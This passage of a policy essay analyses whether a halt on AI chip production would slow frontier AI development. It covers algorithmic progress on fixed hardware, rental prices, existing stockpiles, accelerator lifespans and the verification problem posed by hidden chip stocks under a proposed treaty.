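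The strongest challenge comes from AI that does the research itself. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this cannot set off rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, so their forecasts are not evidence that it can't. The version of their model with labour allows a rough test. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in step with algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

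A^(αλ − β)

where α is labour's share of the research input. If αλ ÷ β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows down. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues cite are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which multiply to 0.64, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow. But these estimates come from a single company. They also count only the number of AI researchers, who might become more skilled as well, and that could be enough to push the result above 1.

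### What a production halt adds

A production halt stops growth in the number of chips. If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow, sales of AI computing capacity would still grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year because of rising spending, so slower transistor scaling does not make a halt unnecessary.

A halt would affect small buyers through prices. Demand for computing would keep rising while supply stayed fixed, so owners could charge more for access to their accelerators. The next table shows how long a capability would take to become a thousand times cheaper under hypothetical changes in the rental price of computing.

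| Rental price of computing | Years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Years if they improve 1.73-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Rises 20% a year | 7.5 | 19 |
| Rises 50% a year | 10 | 48 |

This supports Knaan Harpaz's claim that a halt would restrict open-weight projects more than companies that already own large clusters. A halt would do less to stop a company that released its own weights. Prices also might not keep rising this fast for decades, since customers would give up the least valuable uses of AI first.

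The largest developers already have enough chips for a very large training run. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 10²⁸ operations in six months, roughly 20 times as many as Grok 4's training used and 10,000 times the limit in the draft treaty. The world's installed base was equivalent to about 15 million H100s in January 2026 and has been growing 2.6-fold a year, which would bring it to 39 million by January 2027. A government or company that gathered a quarter of that capacity would have more than six times as much as Colossus 2.

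Those two factors multiply to about 120. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so growth of that size would take about three years from Grok 4's release in 2025. A halt at the end of 2026 might therefore not bind the largest developer until 2028. Knaan Harpaz accepts that existing stockpiles might be sufficient for dangerous training runs, but argues that a halt would at least cap their size and strengthen governments' position in negotiations.

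A later freeze sets a much higher cap. In another run of the AI Futures Model, compute growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, and the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year later than without a stop, because developers have most of the chips they need by 2029. Knaan Harpaz also expects a halt to become politically harder, because more of the stock market and of American economic growth depends on AI each year.

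Resuming production would be risky too. If algorithms had improved threefold a year during a five-year halt, each existing chip could do 243 times as much as before. Knaan Harpaz suggests lifting the halt in small steps to avoid a sudden jump. That would control how fast new chips arrive, but developers could use the better algorithms on old chips at any time. Only limits on training or research, such as those in the treaty, would prevent that.

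### Old accelerators that stay useful

Slower hardware progress also makes existing chips valuable for longer. An owner has reason to keep an old accelerator until its running cost per operation is higher than the full cost per operation of a new one:

years in use = ln (full cost ÷ running cost) ÷ ln p

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so buying and running it costs 11 times as much as running it alone. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the H100 is worth running for about seven years. If the factor is 1.2, it is worth running for about 13 years, and under a performance freeze it stays competitive until it breaks. If buildings and maintenance double the running cost, the seven and 13 years fall to about five and ten. An owner short of electricity might replace it sooner, since a newer chip would do more with the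 same power.

Epoch AI estimates that a new H100 still cost $26,000 in 2025. If its price had fallen in line with a 1.4-fold yearly improvement, it would have cost about $15,000. The price of new units is only an indirect guide to the value of used ones, and it stayed high partly because of a general shortage of accelerators, which a production halt would make worse.

Scher and colleagues assume that AI chips last "typically only a few years", and use this to justify looser rules for selling chips than for selling the equipment that makes them. But their treaty would ban research into better chips, which removes the main reason to retire old ones. A country that bought accelerators under the treaty and then withdrew could probably keep using them for much longer than they assume.

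Better algorithms could easily make up for chip failures. If 10% of accelerators failed each year, half would be gone in about six and a half years. Over the same period, algorithms that improved threefold each year would make each remaining chip more than 1,000 times as productive. Even if algorithms improved only 1.73-fold each year, the shrinking stock would still accomplish about 1.6 times as much each year as the year before.

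Longer-lasting chips would help the treaty in one respect, by letting the council set a much lower cap on output without reducing the services that people already use. The treaty allows enough production to replace ageing chips, plus modest growth for approved uses. A stock equal to 39 million H100s would need replacements equal to 7.8 million a year if chips lasted five years, but only 3 million if they lasted 13.

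Hidden chips are the larger problem. If the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a secret stock that starts at 1% of the total falls to less than 0.01% of it in five years. Under a production halt, its share would stay near 1%, and its owner would face no rivals with newer hardware. Even a small stock could be dangerous. By the treaty's figures, 1,000 H100s would reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵, more than the estimated total for training GPT-4.

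Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They would give each country 120 days to find its own clusters and move them into declared sites while foreign inspectors watch. Knaan Harpaz's proposal has no such step, even though a halt needs it more than the other freezes do. A halt would make any chips already hidden more valuable.
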